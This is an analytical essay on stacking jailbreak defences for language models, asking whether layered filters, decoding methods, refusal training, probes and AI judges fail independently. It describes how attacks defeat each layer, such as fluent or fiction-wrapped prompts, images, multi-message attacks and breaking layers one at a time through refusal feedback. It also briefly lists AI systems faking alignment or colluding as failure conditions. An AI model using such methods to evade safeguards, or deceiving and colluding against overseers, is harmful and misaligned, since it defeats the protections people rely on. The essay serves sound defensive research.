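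Nobody could check the 1 in 10 billion figure by testing, either. To show with 95% confidence that the joint failure rate is that low, a developer would have to run about 30 billion representative attacks without a joint failure. NASA's Butler and Finelli made this point about software for aircraft and other life-critical systems in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argued that experiments can't justify assuming independence when the required failure rates are extremely low, and that the subjective arguments for independence are too weak to make it an axiom.

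Many common causes, such as haste in an emergency operating room, weaken several defences without disabling all of them. In those cases the beta factor model underestimates the protection that a large stack gives. The model also cannot represent layers that compensate for each other's weaknesses.

Choosing a value for β is harder still. Engineers estimate it from failure records, expert judgement or checklists. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has a checklist of 37 questions that produces a β of 1% to 10% for sensors and equipment such as valves. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many of the questions are ambiguous and that nobody has explained the scores. This range comes from industrial hardware, and there is no good reason to think it fits guard models, especially when they are under attack.

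Reliability engineers distinguish the root cause of a failure from the coupling factor that exposes several components to it. At Fukushima, the flood was the root cause and the low position of the equipment was the coupling factor. In layered jailbreak defences, a new jailbreak would be the root cause and shared training data would be a coupling factor. A developer has much more control over shared training data than over new jailbreaks.

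### When the attacker chooses the input

All the averages so far depend on how often each kind of attack occurs. In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (2004), software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini examined what happens when an opponent controls those frequencies. They applied the difficulty model to a pair of intrusion detectors, programs that watch a network for signs of a break-in.

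Littlewood and Strigini argued that security needs probability because defenders don't know what attackers will do or when. Many security specialists had rejected it because attacks are deliberate, not random. Littlewood and Strigini's formula for the chance that both detectors miss the next attack is again the product of the average miss rates plus a covariance. Both terms weight each attack by its frequency, which the attackers decide.

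The two layers that each miss 2% of easy attacks and 38% of hard ones have a true joint failure rate of 7.2% when the attacks are an even mix of both kinds. An attacker who has noticed which kind is hard will send only those, and 14.4% of them will get past both layers. Without any change to the layers, the joint failure rate is then twice the measured average and more than three times the 4% obtained by multiplying the layers' average miss rates.

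The same attacker gains nothing against the pair with opposite strengths, because the joint failure rate is 0.76% in both halves. Littlewood and Strigini recommended measuring detectors separately for each category of attack, since an overall average hides this difference. The advice applies equally well to jailbreak defences, although a category that seems uniform to the tester may still contain a few attacks that nearly always work.

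Scores by category also set an upper limit on joint failure that doesn't depend on independence. Two layers can't jointly miss more of a category than the better of them misses alone. In the pair with opposite strengths, a different layer misses only 2% of each half, so the joint failure rate is at most 2% even if the failures within each half overlap completely.

Littlewood and Strigini describe several ways to make components differ. Separation means keeping them apart, for example by using teams that don't communicate, and at best makes their failures independent. Forced diversity means requiring different designs or methods. Tailored diversity means choosing each layer to be strong against the threats most likely to get past the others, which can make joint failures rarer than independence would. Buying guard models from two companies is mostly separation. Training one guard model on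 attacks that the other misses would be closer to tailoring, but would require records of those misses.

Their example of the internet's root name servers shows that the number of defences alone is a poor measure of the work an attacker must do. There were 13 of these servers, which direct traffic to the right part of the network, and the service could continue as long as one survived. Guessing a good password for each server would take 13 times as much work as guessing one, but if an attacker finds a flaw in software that all of them run, the other twelve add almost no work.

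### Many tries, one layer at a time

A joint failure rate describes a single attempt, but an attacker can usually make many. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of getting past the whole stack, the chance that 1,000 attempts all fail is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. After 3,000 attempts, that chance rises to 95%.

This calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that the attempts are independent. Real attempts usually aren't independent. An identical prompt sent repeatedly to a fixed filter will keep getting the same result, so the true chance of success may be much lower. But an attacker who learns from each refusal may need far fewer than 1,000 attempts.

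Suspending an account after ten blocked attempts reduces the attacker's chance of success on that account from 63% to about 1%. The protection then depends on how easily the attacker can open another account.

Feedback can save an attacker even more work. Imagine three independent layers that each block 99 tries in 100. An attacker who has to beat all three in the same try, with no information about what went wrong, needs a million tries on average. If feedback lets the attacker solve the layers one at a time, each takes about 100 tries, for a total of about 300. A fourth layer raises the first figure to 100 million and the second to 400.

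The figure of 300 depends on strong assumptions. The attacker must know which layer stopped each attempt, and whatever got past the first layer must keep working while the attacker changes the prompt to get past the second. There also can't be any suspensions or patches in the meantime.

The second of these assumptions will often fail. A disguise that hides a request from the prompt filter may also confuse the target model, so that it gives a useless answer. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that the set of inputs that satisfy every layer at once can be far smaller than the layers' separate results suggest, which makes the stack stronger than those results imply. But they also cite a 2026 attack by McKenzie and colleagues that defeated a safeguard pipeline by breaking its stages one at a time.

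A refusal shouldn't reveal which layer acted. Using the same wording for every refusal helps, but timing can also reveal the layer. An immediate refusal suggests a prompt filter, and an answer that stops halfway shows that the prompt filter and the target model's own training have both failed.

To hide this information, a developer would have to hold back each answer until the last check finished, and honest users would learn less about why the system refused them. Hiding it also won't help much if the attacker has a copy of one of the layers, such as a publicly available guard model, and can practise on it in private.

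### One strong layer or several weak ones

If attackers can defeat layers one at a time, a developer may do better to spend the whole budget on a single good layer. With three layers that each stop 90% of tries, an attacker needs about 1,000 tries to beat them all at once, but only 30 to beat them separately. With one layer that stops 99%, the attacker needs 100. Littlewood and Strigini mention a related objection to redundancy in security, that an attacker who can defeat one system will have no trouble defeating a second copy of it.

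When failures are correlated, one strong layer can beat two weaker ones even if the attacker doesn't adapt. Two layers that each miss 10% of attacks will both miss 1% plus 9% times φ, the correlation between their failures, so a single layer that misses 2% does better whenever φ is above about 0.11. A fair comparison should also hold false refusals constant. If the two weak layers each wrongly block a different 1% of harmless requests, they block 2% in total, so the single layer can use a stricter threshold that also wrongly blocks 2%, which should lower its miss rate further.

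The weak point of this argument is that the developer has to know the strong layer is strong. If there is a 1 in 20 chance that someone finds a trick that defeats it completely, its expected miss rate rises from 2% to 6.9%. If the two weaker layers, with φ = 0.4, each have the same chance of being completely defeated by a separate trick, their joint failure rate rises only from 4.6% to about 5.4%, because when one is defeated, the other usually still works. If a single trick would defeat both, the joint failure rate is 9.4%, and the strong layer is again the better choice.

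Developers can often add a cheap second layer to a strong one, and they should look for one with different weaknesses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* recommends that researchers often favour less correlated techniques over ones that fail less often. The joint-failure formula supports this, since the candidate with the lower miss rate can give worse combined protection. If the first layer misses 10% of attacks, adding a second that also misses 10%, with a correlation of φ = 0.4 between their failures, leaves a joint failure rate of 4.6%. Adding an independent layer that misses 20% leaves 2%.

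## What each layer relies on, and what the layers share

A developer who wants a second layer with different weaknesses has to know what each layer responds to. Two defences that respond to the same feature of an attack tend to miss the same attacks, even if one inspects the prompt and the other inspects the answer.

Chen and colleagues survey defences for models that read text and for models that also read images, and propose a few principles for each layer. The perception layer should compare the model's responses to altered copies of a prompt and examine its gradients. The generation layer should use safety-aware decoding and output review, and the parameter layer should use preference alignment with adversarial examples. In the body of the survey, however, they sort text defences differently and list gradient detection among methods that change the model's weights, although it doesn't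 change them. A defence's layer describes where it acts, which may have little to do with what it depends on.

### Inspecting the prompt

A likelihood filter uses a language model to measure how predictable a prompt is. The model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of one) based on the tokens before it. The usual measure is perplexity, the exponential of minus the average log probability of the tokens. If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50. Ordinary prose scores low, while some attacks contain gibberish, found by automated search, that scores very high. Chen and colleagues describe a version that also uses the prompt's length, which reduces false refusals.

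A likelihood filter fails against fluent attacks. *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tested one against six attacks on Vicuna, an open model with weak safety training. The filter cut the success rate of the one attack that used gibberish from 100% to zero, but made no difference to the other five, which used readable language.

Another group of defences checks whether the target model responds consistently to altered copies of a prompt. SmoothLLM randomly changes some characters in each copy, runs the target model on every copy and combines the results. JailGuard has 19 ways of altering text or images, and flags the input if the answers to the copies differ by more than a set threshold. Both rely on alterations disrupting jailbreaks more than they disrupt ordinary requests.

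Suppose a defence of this kind makes ten copies and follows the majority. If a jailbreak has an independent 30% chance of surviving the changes in each copy, it will succeed on at least six of the ten only about 5% of the time. If the chance is 90%, it will do so more than 99% of the time, so voting makes a robust attack slightly more reliable. JailGuard can also miss such an attack, because it looks for inconsistent responses and the target model may give a harmful answer to every copy.

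Paraphrasing a prompt changes more of it than altering characters does, but it preserves the meaning, so it can fail against attacks that work through meaning. In Xu and colleagues' tests, paraphrasing reduced the gibberish attack's success rate from 100% to 20%, but an attack that wraps the request in layers of fiction still succeeded every time.

Gradient-sensitivity detection uses a language model's gradients, which measure how much a small change in each weight would alter the model's error on a piece of text. In *GradSafe*, Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024) attach a compliant reply to the user's prompt and compute the gradient for certain weights that matter for safety. They found that jailbreak prompts produce similar patterns in these weights, while harmless prompts produce different ones. GradSafe therefore compares each new pattern with a stored unsafe one using cosine similarity,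 which is 1 if the two point in the same direction, and flags the prompt if the average similarity is high.

Without further training, GradSafe running on Meta's Llama-2 detected jailbreak prompts better than Llama Guard, which Meta had trained on a large dataset. The pattern GradSafe detects presumably reflects the conflict between a compliant reply and the model's refusal training. If so, it should fade when a prompt is disguised so that complying conflicts less with that training. An attacker can also target the similarity score directly. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports that an adaptive attack of this kind made GradSafe ineffective.

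An input guard model relies on what it learned from labelled examples. Unlike the altered-copy and gradient methods, it doesn't depend on how the target model reacts. It fails on requests that differ too much from its examples, on kinds of harm that the labelling policy doesn't cover, and on harm that isn't in the text it receives. One variant in the survey deletes tokens from the prompt one by one and blocks the prompt if the filter classifies any shortened version as harmful. This can defeat padding that hides a harmful request from the filter, but the filter still has to recognise the remaining text as harmful.

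### Steering and reviewing the answer

Safety-aware decoding changes the probabilities the target model uses to pick its words. Xu and colleagues noticed that even when a jailbreak makes "Sure" the most probable first word, openings such as "Sorry" usually remain among the top candidates. Their method, SafeDecoding, makes these openings more probable.

It starts with an "expert", a copy of the target model with extra refusal training. Xu and colleagues gave the target model 36 harmful requests from 18 categories, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to select the answers that were effective refusals, and trained the copy on them. When a user sends a prompt, both models rank the possible next tokens. SafeDecoding keeps the tokens that rank high with both, extending the two lists until they have at least five tokens in common. Each remaining token gets the score:

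new probability = target's probability + α × (expert's probability − target's probability)

SafeDecoding then rescales the scores to add up to 1. Xu and colleagues set α to 3. Suppose the target model gives "Sure" 70% and "Sorry" 10%, while the expert gives them 50% and 30%. The new probabilities are 10% and 70%, so a fairly small disagreement reverses the order. SafeDecoding does this for the first two tokens only, and the target model writes the rest alone. This adds 3% to 7% to the time per token.

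The method fails when the expert and the target model assign the same probabilities, because the bracket in the formula is then zero and nothing changes. The expert is a copy of the target model trained on the target's own refusals, so a disguise that works on one may well work on the other.

The protection can also fail after the opening of a response. In 31 of 250 responses, the model first refused and then agreed. Xu and colleagues call this rare, although it is about 12%. Their attack success rate can miss these cases because it counts any answer containing a stock refusal phrase as a failed attack. They also had GPT-4 rate how harmful the answers were, which is a better check.

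Output review checks only what the target model wrote, so a disguise in the prompt needn't affect it. It fails if the answer is encoded or contains only one harmless-looking part of a larger plan.

A separate guard model that reviews the answer has its own weights, but some methods ask the target model to judge its own answer, and it can repeat its original mistake. Self-review can also produce many false refusals. When Xu and colleagues tried it with Llama-2, the model's score on a general helpfulness test fell from 6.38 to 1.31 out of 10, probably because it flagged so many harmless answers as harmful.

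Chen and colleagues describe ECSO ("Eyes Closed, Safety On"), a method for models that read images. It converts the image into text so that the model's text-based refusal training can take effect. This works only if the description mentions whatever is harmful in the image and the model would have refused the same request in writing.

### Training the model to refuse

Developers commonly train refusals with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each training example consists of a harmful prompt, a refusal R and a harmful answer H. DPO compares the model in training with a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before this stage, by computing a margin:

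m = log(p(R) / p₀(R)) − log(p(H) / p₀(H))

Here p is a probability under the model being trained, and p₀ is the same probability under the reference model. Training minimises −log σ(βm), where σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how sensitive the result is to the margin m. This rewards the model for making the refusal more likely, relative to the harmful answer, than it was under the reference model.

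Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, point out that the margin can grow without the refusal becoming more likely. If one harmful answer becomes a hundred times less likely and the probability of the refusal stays the same, the loss falls, even if the model becomes more likely to give a different harmful answer. Once the margin is wide, DPO also has little further effect on the refusal.

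Their second concern is that a fairly small and often mostly English set of examples has to teach safe behaviour for an almost unlimited range of prompts. *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found that models also learn unevenly from the preference pairs, which leads to overfitting.

For each example, adversarial training looks for the small change to the input, within a set limit, that makes the harmful answer most likely. It then adjusts the weights to minimise the loss under that change, with the aim of making the model prefer the refusal despite it.

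Weng, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Adversary-Aware DPO*, applied this to models that read images. They altered either the pixels or the internal numbers that represent the image and the text, and trained the reference model against such changes too. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) has a version for text models that alters the numbers representing the words, which takes far less computation than searching over actual words. The method's weakness is that these changes are small, and a request in another language, or one spread over several messages, may differ from the training examples by much more.

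### The first few words

Safety training that looks thorough can mainly change how answers begin. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained versions of Llama-2 and Google's Gemma with the base models, which had no safety training. Given 330 harmful instructions, the trained Llama-2 began 96% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

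Qi and colleagues then forced the base models to begin their answers with a short refusal phrase. The most effective phrase cut the share of harmful answers from 69% to 2% for Llama-2 and from 85% to 1% for Gemma, making the base models almost as safe as models with safety training.

To see whether safety training had used this shortcut, Qi and colleagues gave pairs of safety-trained and base models the same harmful answers and compared the models' predictions token by token. The predictions differed much more over the first few tokens than later. When they supplied the start of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models' rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50% as the supplied text got longer.

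Qi and colleagues suggest that models continue harmful openings because training contains so few examples of recovering from one. People who write model answers don't normally begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so it is hardly ever penalised for continuing one. Qi and colleagues improved robustness by adding training examples that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, and Zhao and colleagues use the same idea.

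Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical explanation in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. Once an answer has begun as a refusal, even the base model can predict much of the rest, so training on the later tokens changes the model little. If the base model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient at that position is smaller than a constant times √(2ε). With ε at 0.02, the bound is a fifth of the constant. But in their measurements the probabilities settled at around 0.5, where the bound is too loose to be informative. The theorem gives a plausible reason for the pattern, but it doesn't prove that this is the reason in real models.

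Lyu and colleagues also argue that longer refusals aren't enough. They found that a short harmful passage inserted into an answer could turn it harmful even after a long refusal. They propose training models to recover at any point in an answer.

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShallowDefend*, take the opposite approach and use the opening of the answer. Their model starts every answer by assessing the user's intent and writing down whether to comply or refuse. Reinforcement learning rewards the correct decision. They tested the model on attacks that spread a harmful request over several messages. Across five test sets, the average share of safe replies from Llama-3.1-8B rose from 60% to 90%.

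They describe the loss of helpfulness as modest, but false refusals rose from 10% to 20% on one test and from 30% to 54% on another. On jailbreaks written by people, still only 59% of replies were safe. The opening is an efficient place to intervene, but the rest of the answer still depends on that single point.

### Reading the model's internal state

A hidden-state probe is a small classifier that reads the target model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Probes don't fit neatly into the three layers, because they don't change the model's weights and they read neither the wording of the prompt nor the finished answer. A developer can run them before the answer starts or while the model is writing it.

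Chen and colleagues cite work showing that harmful and harmless prompts form two clusters in a model's activations, a difference that a probe can detect. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found a particularly clear signal of harmfulness at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Reinserting this marker partway through an answer brings out the signal there too, and a linear classifier can separate harmful cases from harmless ones. The signal gets stronger as the answer gets longer.

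Whether a probe adds much to refusal training depends on why the refusal failed. *EVA* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier research to describe jailbreaks as shifting a model's activations from a harmful region into a benign one, so that the model treats the request as harmless. A probe that reads the shifted activations would probably miss the attack too. But if the activations still represent the request as harmful while the model complies, a probe can catch the attack.

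A disguise might hide the purpose of a prompt, but the harm might then become obvious in the activations once the model starts answering. This is a good reason to run probes throughout the answer, though it doesn't show how often they would catch an attack that the other layers miss.

### The target model's refusals as a common cause

Several defences in different layers depend on the target model's tendency to refuse. The altered-copy methods need the model to refuse at least some of the copies. GradSafe examines weights connected with safety, SafeDecoding amplifies refusals already among the model's possible outputs, and ECSO converts images to text so that the model can recognise what it should refuse. If the model has never learned to refuse a certain kind of request, all of these defences may fail.

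Xu and colleagues' results on Vicuna show how large the overlap can be. For comparison with SafeDecoding, they tested six other defences separately:

- a likelihood filter
- paraphrasing
- splitting words into unusual tokens
- a reminder to answer responsibly
- examples of refusals placed before the request
- self-review of the answer

The first five defences missed every attempt at the attack that uses layers of fiction, and self-review missed 88%. So 88% of attempts got past all six, whatever the correlation between them. In an equal mix of the six attacks, this attack alone brings the joint failure rate to at least 14.7%, about seven times the 2.1% obtained by multiplying the six defences' average miss rates.

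This calculation combines separate tests, but in an assembled stack the defences would affect one another, since paraphrasing changes the prompt that the others receive. The success rates also count any answer without a refusal phrase, even if it was little use to an attacker. Still, the likely reason for the overlap is that the likelihood filter missed the attack because the text was fluent, and the next four defences all relied on Vicuna to refuse, which it rarely did.

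SafeDecoding also relies on Vicuna's refusals, but it stopped this attack completely, so two defences that share a dependency can still perform differently. The probability of a refusal was apparently too low for Vicuna to refuse under ordinary decoding, but high enough for SafeDecoding to amplify.

Reliance on an answer's opening words is a narrower version of the same problem. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) notes that SafeDecoding protects the first two tokens of an answer and that MOGU, a similar method, protects the first five. Ordinary safety training is already concentrated on these tokens, so adding such a method strengthens the opening but adds little protection against an answer that turns harmful later.

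### Shared data and shared judges

Layers with separate weights may still have learned much the same things. SafeDecoding's expert is a copy of the target model, and Llama Guard is a fine-tuned Llama model, so it may have some of the same gaps as a Llama target. The studies also draw on the same public collections of harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues trained on some of the harmful instructions that Qi and colleagues used for testing, and Ma and colleagues built their training attacks from a collection that Xu and colleagues used as a test. A developer who combined defences from these papers could easily end up training one layer on the examples used to test another.

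Layers can also share a definition of harm through the model that judges training answers. Ma and colleagues note that methods for training safer multi-message behaviour generally rely on a harmfulness classifier, a preference labeller or a guard model to determine which answers count as safe. They found that such judges disagree on a substantial fraction of cases. If a developer uses the same guard model to score training answers and to review the finished product, any kind of harm it misses can get past both the parameter layer and the generation layer.

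One version of Ma and colleagues' method needs no judge during training. Each practice conversation comes from a request already labelled harmful or harmless, and the program checks the model's decision against that label. This removes the judge's mistakes but not the shared definition of harm, because somebody still had to choose which requests to call harmful.

### Harm in images and across messages

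A model that reads images usually consists of an image encoder, a language model, and a component that translates the encoder's output into a form the language model can use. Weng and colleagues note that such models often lack safety training as a complete system, so the whole can be unsafe even if the language model is aligned. The survey also cites evidence that the extra training for images can undo some of a model's earlier safety training.

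An attacker who puts the harmful part of a request into a picture can weaken several defences at once. A text-only likelihood filter or guard model receives only a harmless caption. The target model may process the harmful content in the picture without applying the refusals it learned from text. Wang and colleagues add that the harm may be in words written in the image or in the scene as a whole, so extracting the words catches only some of it.

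Output review is less exposed to this common cause because the answer is still text. Pairing a text-only input guard with output review should therefore protect better against image attacks than adding a second text-only input guard. But if the answer makes sense only together with the image, the output guard needs the image as input too.

Spreading harm over several messages weakens even more layers. Each message can look harmless to an input guard, and each answer to an output reviewer. Ma and colleagues explain that the conversation also leads the target model to a point where it would naturally begin its reply by complying, so its refusal training may not take effect either. Without added defences, Llama-3.1-8B gave safe replies to only 38% of the multi-message jailbreaks written by people.

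Giving every check the whole conversation would make some of these attacks visible, but it would take more computation. If the user spreads the request over separate conversations, every layer that works within a single conversation still has the same gap.

### Seven alignment techniques compared

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Leonard Dung and Florian Mai made a broader comparison of shared weaknesses in October 2025. They were concerned with catastrophes caused by highly capable AI, and jailbreaks appear only as an example. They assessed seven techniques:

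- reinforcement learning from human feedback
- reinforcement learning from AI feedback
- weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model
- debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge
- representation engineering, which reads and alters a model's activations
- iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AI systems and trains a stronger system on the results
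- Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals

For each technique, they asked whether each of seven conditions could make it fail. The first is that developers are unwilling to make the sacrifices safety requires, and the second is an extreme or sudden jump in AI capability. Two others are that AI systems pretend to be aligned from early in training and that they collude with one another. Another is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad task makes a model misbehave broadly. The last two are that judging work is no easier than doing it, and that a model generalises from its safety training in dangerous ways.

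Their table pairs seven techniques with seven failure conditions. Of the 49 combinations, they mark 27 as failures, 19 as safe and 3 as unclear. Human and AI feedback, the two techniques closest to current practice, share five failure conditions. AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation have the same six. Dung and Mai attribute this overlap to the training process all three share. All the techniques except Scientist AI are vulnerable to dangerous generalisation.

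Debate and representation engineering make a much better pair, since the only condition marked against both is dangerous generalisation. Human feedback and representation engineering share two conditions. This pair is the closest to a jailbreak stack, because human feedback belongs to the parameter layer and representation engineering uses activations, as probes do. The comparison gives some support to combining refusal training with a probe, though a probe reads activations rather than altering them.

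These marks are judgements supported by argument, and Dung and Mai call the analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". Some marks are inconsistent with the text. The table lists iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but the text says it may be prone to both. The 2026 conference version has the same discrepancy.

A mark in the table also means only that a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under some condition. The table doesn't show how often two techniques fail on the same occasion, so readers can't calculate a failure correlation from it. The analysis deliberately leaves out monitoring, including the guard models and output review that jailbreak defence depends on.

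### Comparing the defences

Chen and colleagues did not measure any combination of defences. They write that altering prompts, evaluating responses and fine-tuning complement one another, but they support this only by describing how each works. Differences in design suggest that two layers may fail independently, but they don't prove it, because layers that read different signals can still be weak against the same attacks. The table below can help a developer choose which pairs to test, but it doesn't show whether a pair fails independently.

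| Defence | Signal it reads | Known blind spot | Dependency shared with other layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | How predictable the prompt's wording is | Fluent attacks | Text-only input, shared with text guard models |
| Altered-copy check | How the target model's answers change when the prompt changes | Attacks that survive rewording | Target model's refusals |
| Gradient-sensitivity detection | Gradients of safety-related weights, given a compliant reply | Attacks aimed at the similarity score | Refusal training of the model whose gradients it reads |
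| Input guard model | Content of the prompt | Unfamiliar disguises; harm in images or spread over messages | Training data and definition of harm |
| Safety-aware decoding | Difference between the target's and the expert's word probabilities | Requests that both models accept; answers that turn harmful after the opening | Target model's weights, refusals and opening words |
| Output review | Content of the answer | Coded answers; harm split into harmless-looking parts | Definition of harm; target model's judgement if it reviews itself |
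| Preference alignment with adversarial examples | The conversation as the target model represents it | Inputs far from the training examples; harmful text already in the answer | Training data, judges and opening words |
| Hidden-state probe | Target model's activations | Attacks that make harmful activations look benign | Target model's internal representation of harm |

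## Experiments on AI judges and combined defences with fixed test cases

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 run AI judges, which are language models that assess text or actions, on the same labelled cases and compare their mistakes. Others test combinations of jailbreak defences.

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose the cases or attacks in advance, and no attacker adapted them to the defence. This design works well for disproving independence, because if two layers miss the same cases even when nobody is looking for them, multiplying their miss rates is already wrong. A result close to independence is weaker evidence, because it holds only for that mix of cases, and an attacker can choose a different one.

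### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

A developer might use models from different companies in the hope of getting independent layers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, and the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on HELM, a leaderboard from Stanford. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

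Each HELM question has three wrong answers, so two models that both answered wrongly would agree 33% of the time if they chose at random. The average pair agreed 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the average pair agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company.

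One pair of models, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models, but agreement that high suggests there may be an undisclosed one. Buying models from separate companies therefore doesn't guarantee that the models are different.

These percentages can't be read as failure correlations for guard models. A guard model usually has only two possible answers, harmful and harmless, so two guards that are both wrong always agree. What matters for a stack is how often they are wrong about the same case. A measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to this. In its simplest form, it is:

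overlap = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models agree here when both are right or both are wrong. If two guards are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they are both right on 81% of cases and both wrong on 1%, so the expected agreement is 82%. If they are instead both wrong on 5%, they are both right on 85% and agree on 90%. The overlap is then (90 − 82)/(100 − 82), or 0.44. For two equally accurate models, this equals φ. The full version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

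Goel and colleagues applied the full version to 130 models. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The overlap rose with accuracy on both difficult exam questions and a set of reasoning tasks. The overlap was only slightly higher on harder questions, so shared difficulty doesn't seem to explain much of the trend.

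Both studies found that better models make more similar mistakes, but their evidence is not entirely independent because both used the Hugging Face leaderboard. Errors in the answer key could also contribute to the similarity, since a wrong key would penalise every good model on the same question. Neither study tested models on recognising harmful requests. The results are a good reason to doubt that two capable guard models fail independently, but they don't give φ for any particular pair.

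Goel and colleagues also had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after adjusting for those models' actual accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%). A guard model that closely resembles the target model may be similarly lenient towards the target's answers.

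Kim and colleagues simulated 20 companies that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same job applicants and interviewed the top quarter, a setup similar to a very large stack of defences. If the rankings had been random and independent, about 0.3% of applicants would have had no interviews, but in the simulation around 20% had none. Not all of this is shared error, since some applicants were presumably unsuitable and every good screener should reject them.

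### Rules and judges on the same actions

Yang directly measured joint failures of gates on AI agents. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as by running commands or deleting files, and a gate checks each action before it happens. These gates aren't jailbreak defences, but developers stack them for the same reason.

The test set contained 1,119 labelled actions, of which a gate should block 560, allow 379 and warn about 180. One gate was a rule layer, a list of 174 text patterns that mark an action as dangerous. The other four were language models acting as judges: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. All four judges saw the same text of each action.

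Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 dangerous actions, or 10.5%. If their failures had been independent, both would have missed the same 1.1% of actions. They actually missed the same 29, or 5.2%, giving a φ of about 0.43. The rule layer missed 13.4%. If its failures had been independent of Opus's, both would have missed the same 1.4% of actions. They actually missed the same seven, or 1.3%.

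Yang converts such results into "multiplication-equivalent layers", the number of independent, equally good layers that would produce the observed joint failure rate:

n = ln(joint failure rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. For Haiku and Opus, g is 10.5%, so n = ln(0.052)/ln(0.105) = 2.96/2.25, or about 1.3. For the rule layer and Opus, g is 11.9% and n is about 2.06, slightly above 2 because the two layers missed slightly less together than they would if their misses were independent.

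The second judge caught 30 of the 59 actions that the first one missed, even though the two together count as only 1.3 layers. The scale is logarithmic, so when a single layer misses about a tenth of cases, adding a third of a layer is enough to halve the misses.

The count can also be misleadingly high when two layers have very different miss rates. If one layer misses 10% of cases and the other 50%, n is 1.54 even when the weaker layer misses everything the stronger one misses. Yang therefore reports the lowest possible value beside each result, which is 1.0 for Haiku and Opus.

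### When a gate refers the action to a human

The gates could also refer an action to a human reviewer. In the figures above, a referral counts as a catch. Yang repeated the analysis counting referrals as misses, which would be right for a system with no reviewer available.

Counting referrals as misses changed five conclusions. GPT-5.5 had referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, far more than any other gate, so its miss rate rose from 1.4% to 9.8%. It had been by far the most accurate judge, but now it was an ordinary one. Its failures had also seemed less correlated with those of the other judges, but much of that difference disappeared. In all five cases, the lenient count had favoured the judge that referred the most.

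The study had no human reviewers, so its results don't show which count is right. But for a jailbreak filter that only flags conversations for later review, the strict count is right, because the user already has the answer by then.

On the strict count, any two judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, whereas the rule layer with any one judge was worth 1.9 to 2.1. All four judges together missed 19 actions, while the rule layer and a single judge missed 7 to 14, depending on the judge. A fifth judge from another company, DeepSeek, overlapped with the others about as much as the Claude models did with each other.

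### Accuracy alone was a poor guide

When Yang added a new layer to stacks of three judges, a rule layer caught between 17 and 28 of the dangerous actions that a stack had missed, and a fourth judge caught between 0 and 13. Someone choosing a new layer would probably compare the candidates' accuracy, which would not have revealed this difference. On the strict count, the rule layer alone missed 13.9% of dangerous actions and the individual judges missed 13.3% on average.

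Improving a layer didn't necessarily improve the stack. Extra rules for cloud computing reduced the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but they added nothing to any three-judge stack because the judges had already caught the additional actions those rules covered. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions but caught two or three that each stack had missed.

The obvious explanation is that the rules match strings of text while the judges interpret what an action would do. Ghanem had argued that checkers built from similar AI models share blind spots, and that rule-based tools can avoid these for the kinds of fault they cover. But on a collection of actions from areas the rules weren't written for, the rule layer missed 53% of dangerous actions, compared with about 6% on the other two collections. A layer that misses half of all dangerous actions only halves the other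 layer's misses, even if the two layers fail independently.

It is less clear why the judges fail together. They may share flaws, or some actions may be hard for any judge to assess, the effect Eckhardt and Lee described. Difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the judges' excess joint failures, depending on how Yang measured it.

The evidence does not show that the rule layer and a judge are independent. Yang's own software project produced both the rule layer and all three collections, and its developers had tuned or patched the rules on two of those collections. The pairs had too few joint failures to establish independence, and they failed the statistical test Yang had planned for it.

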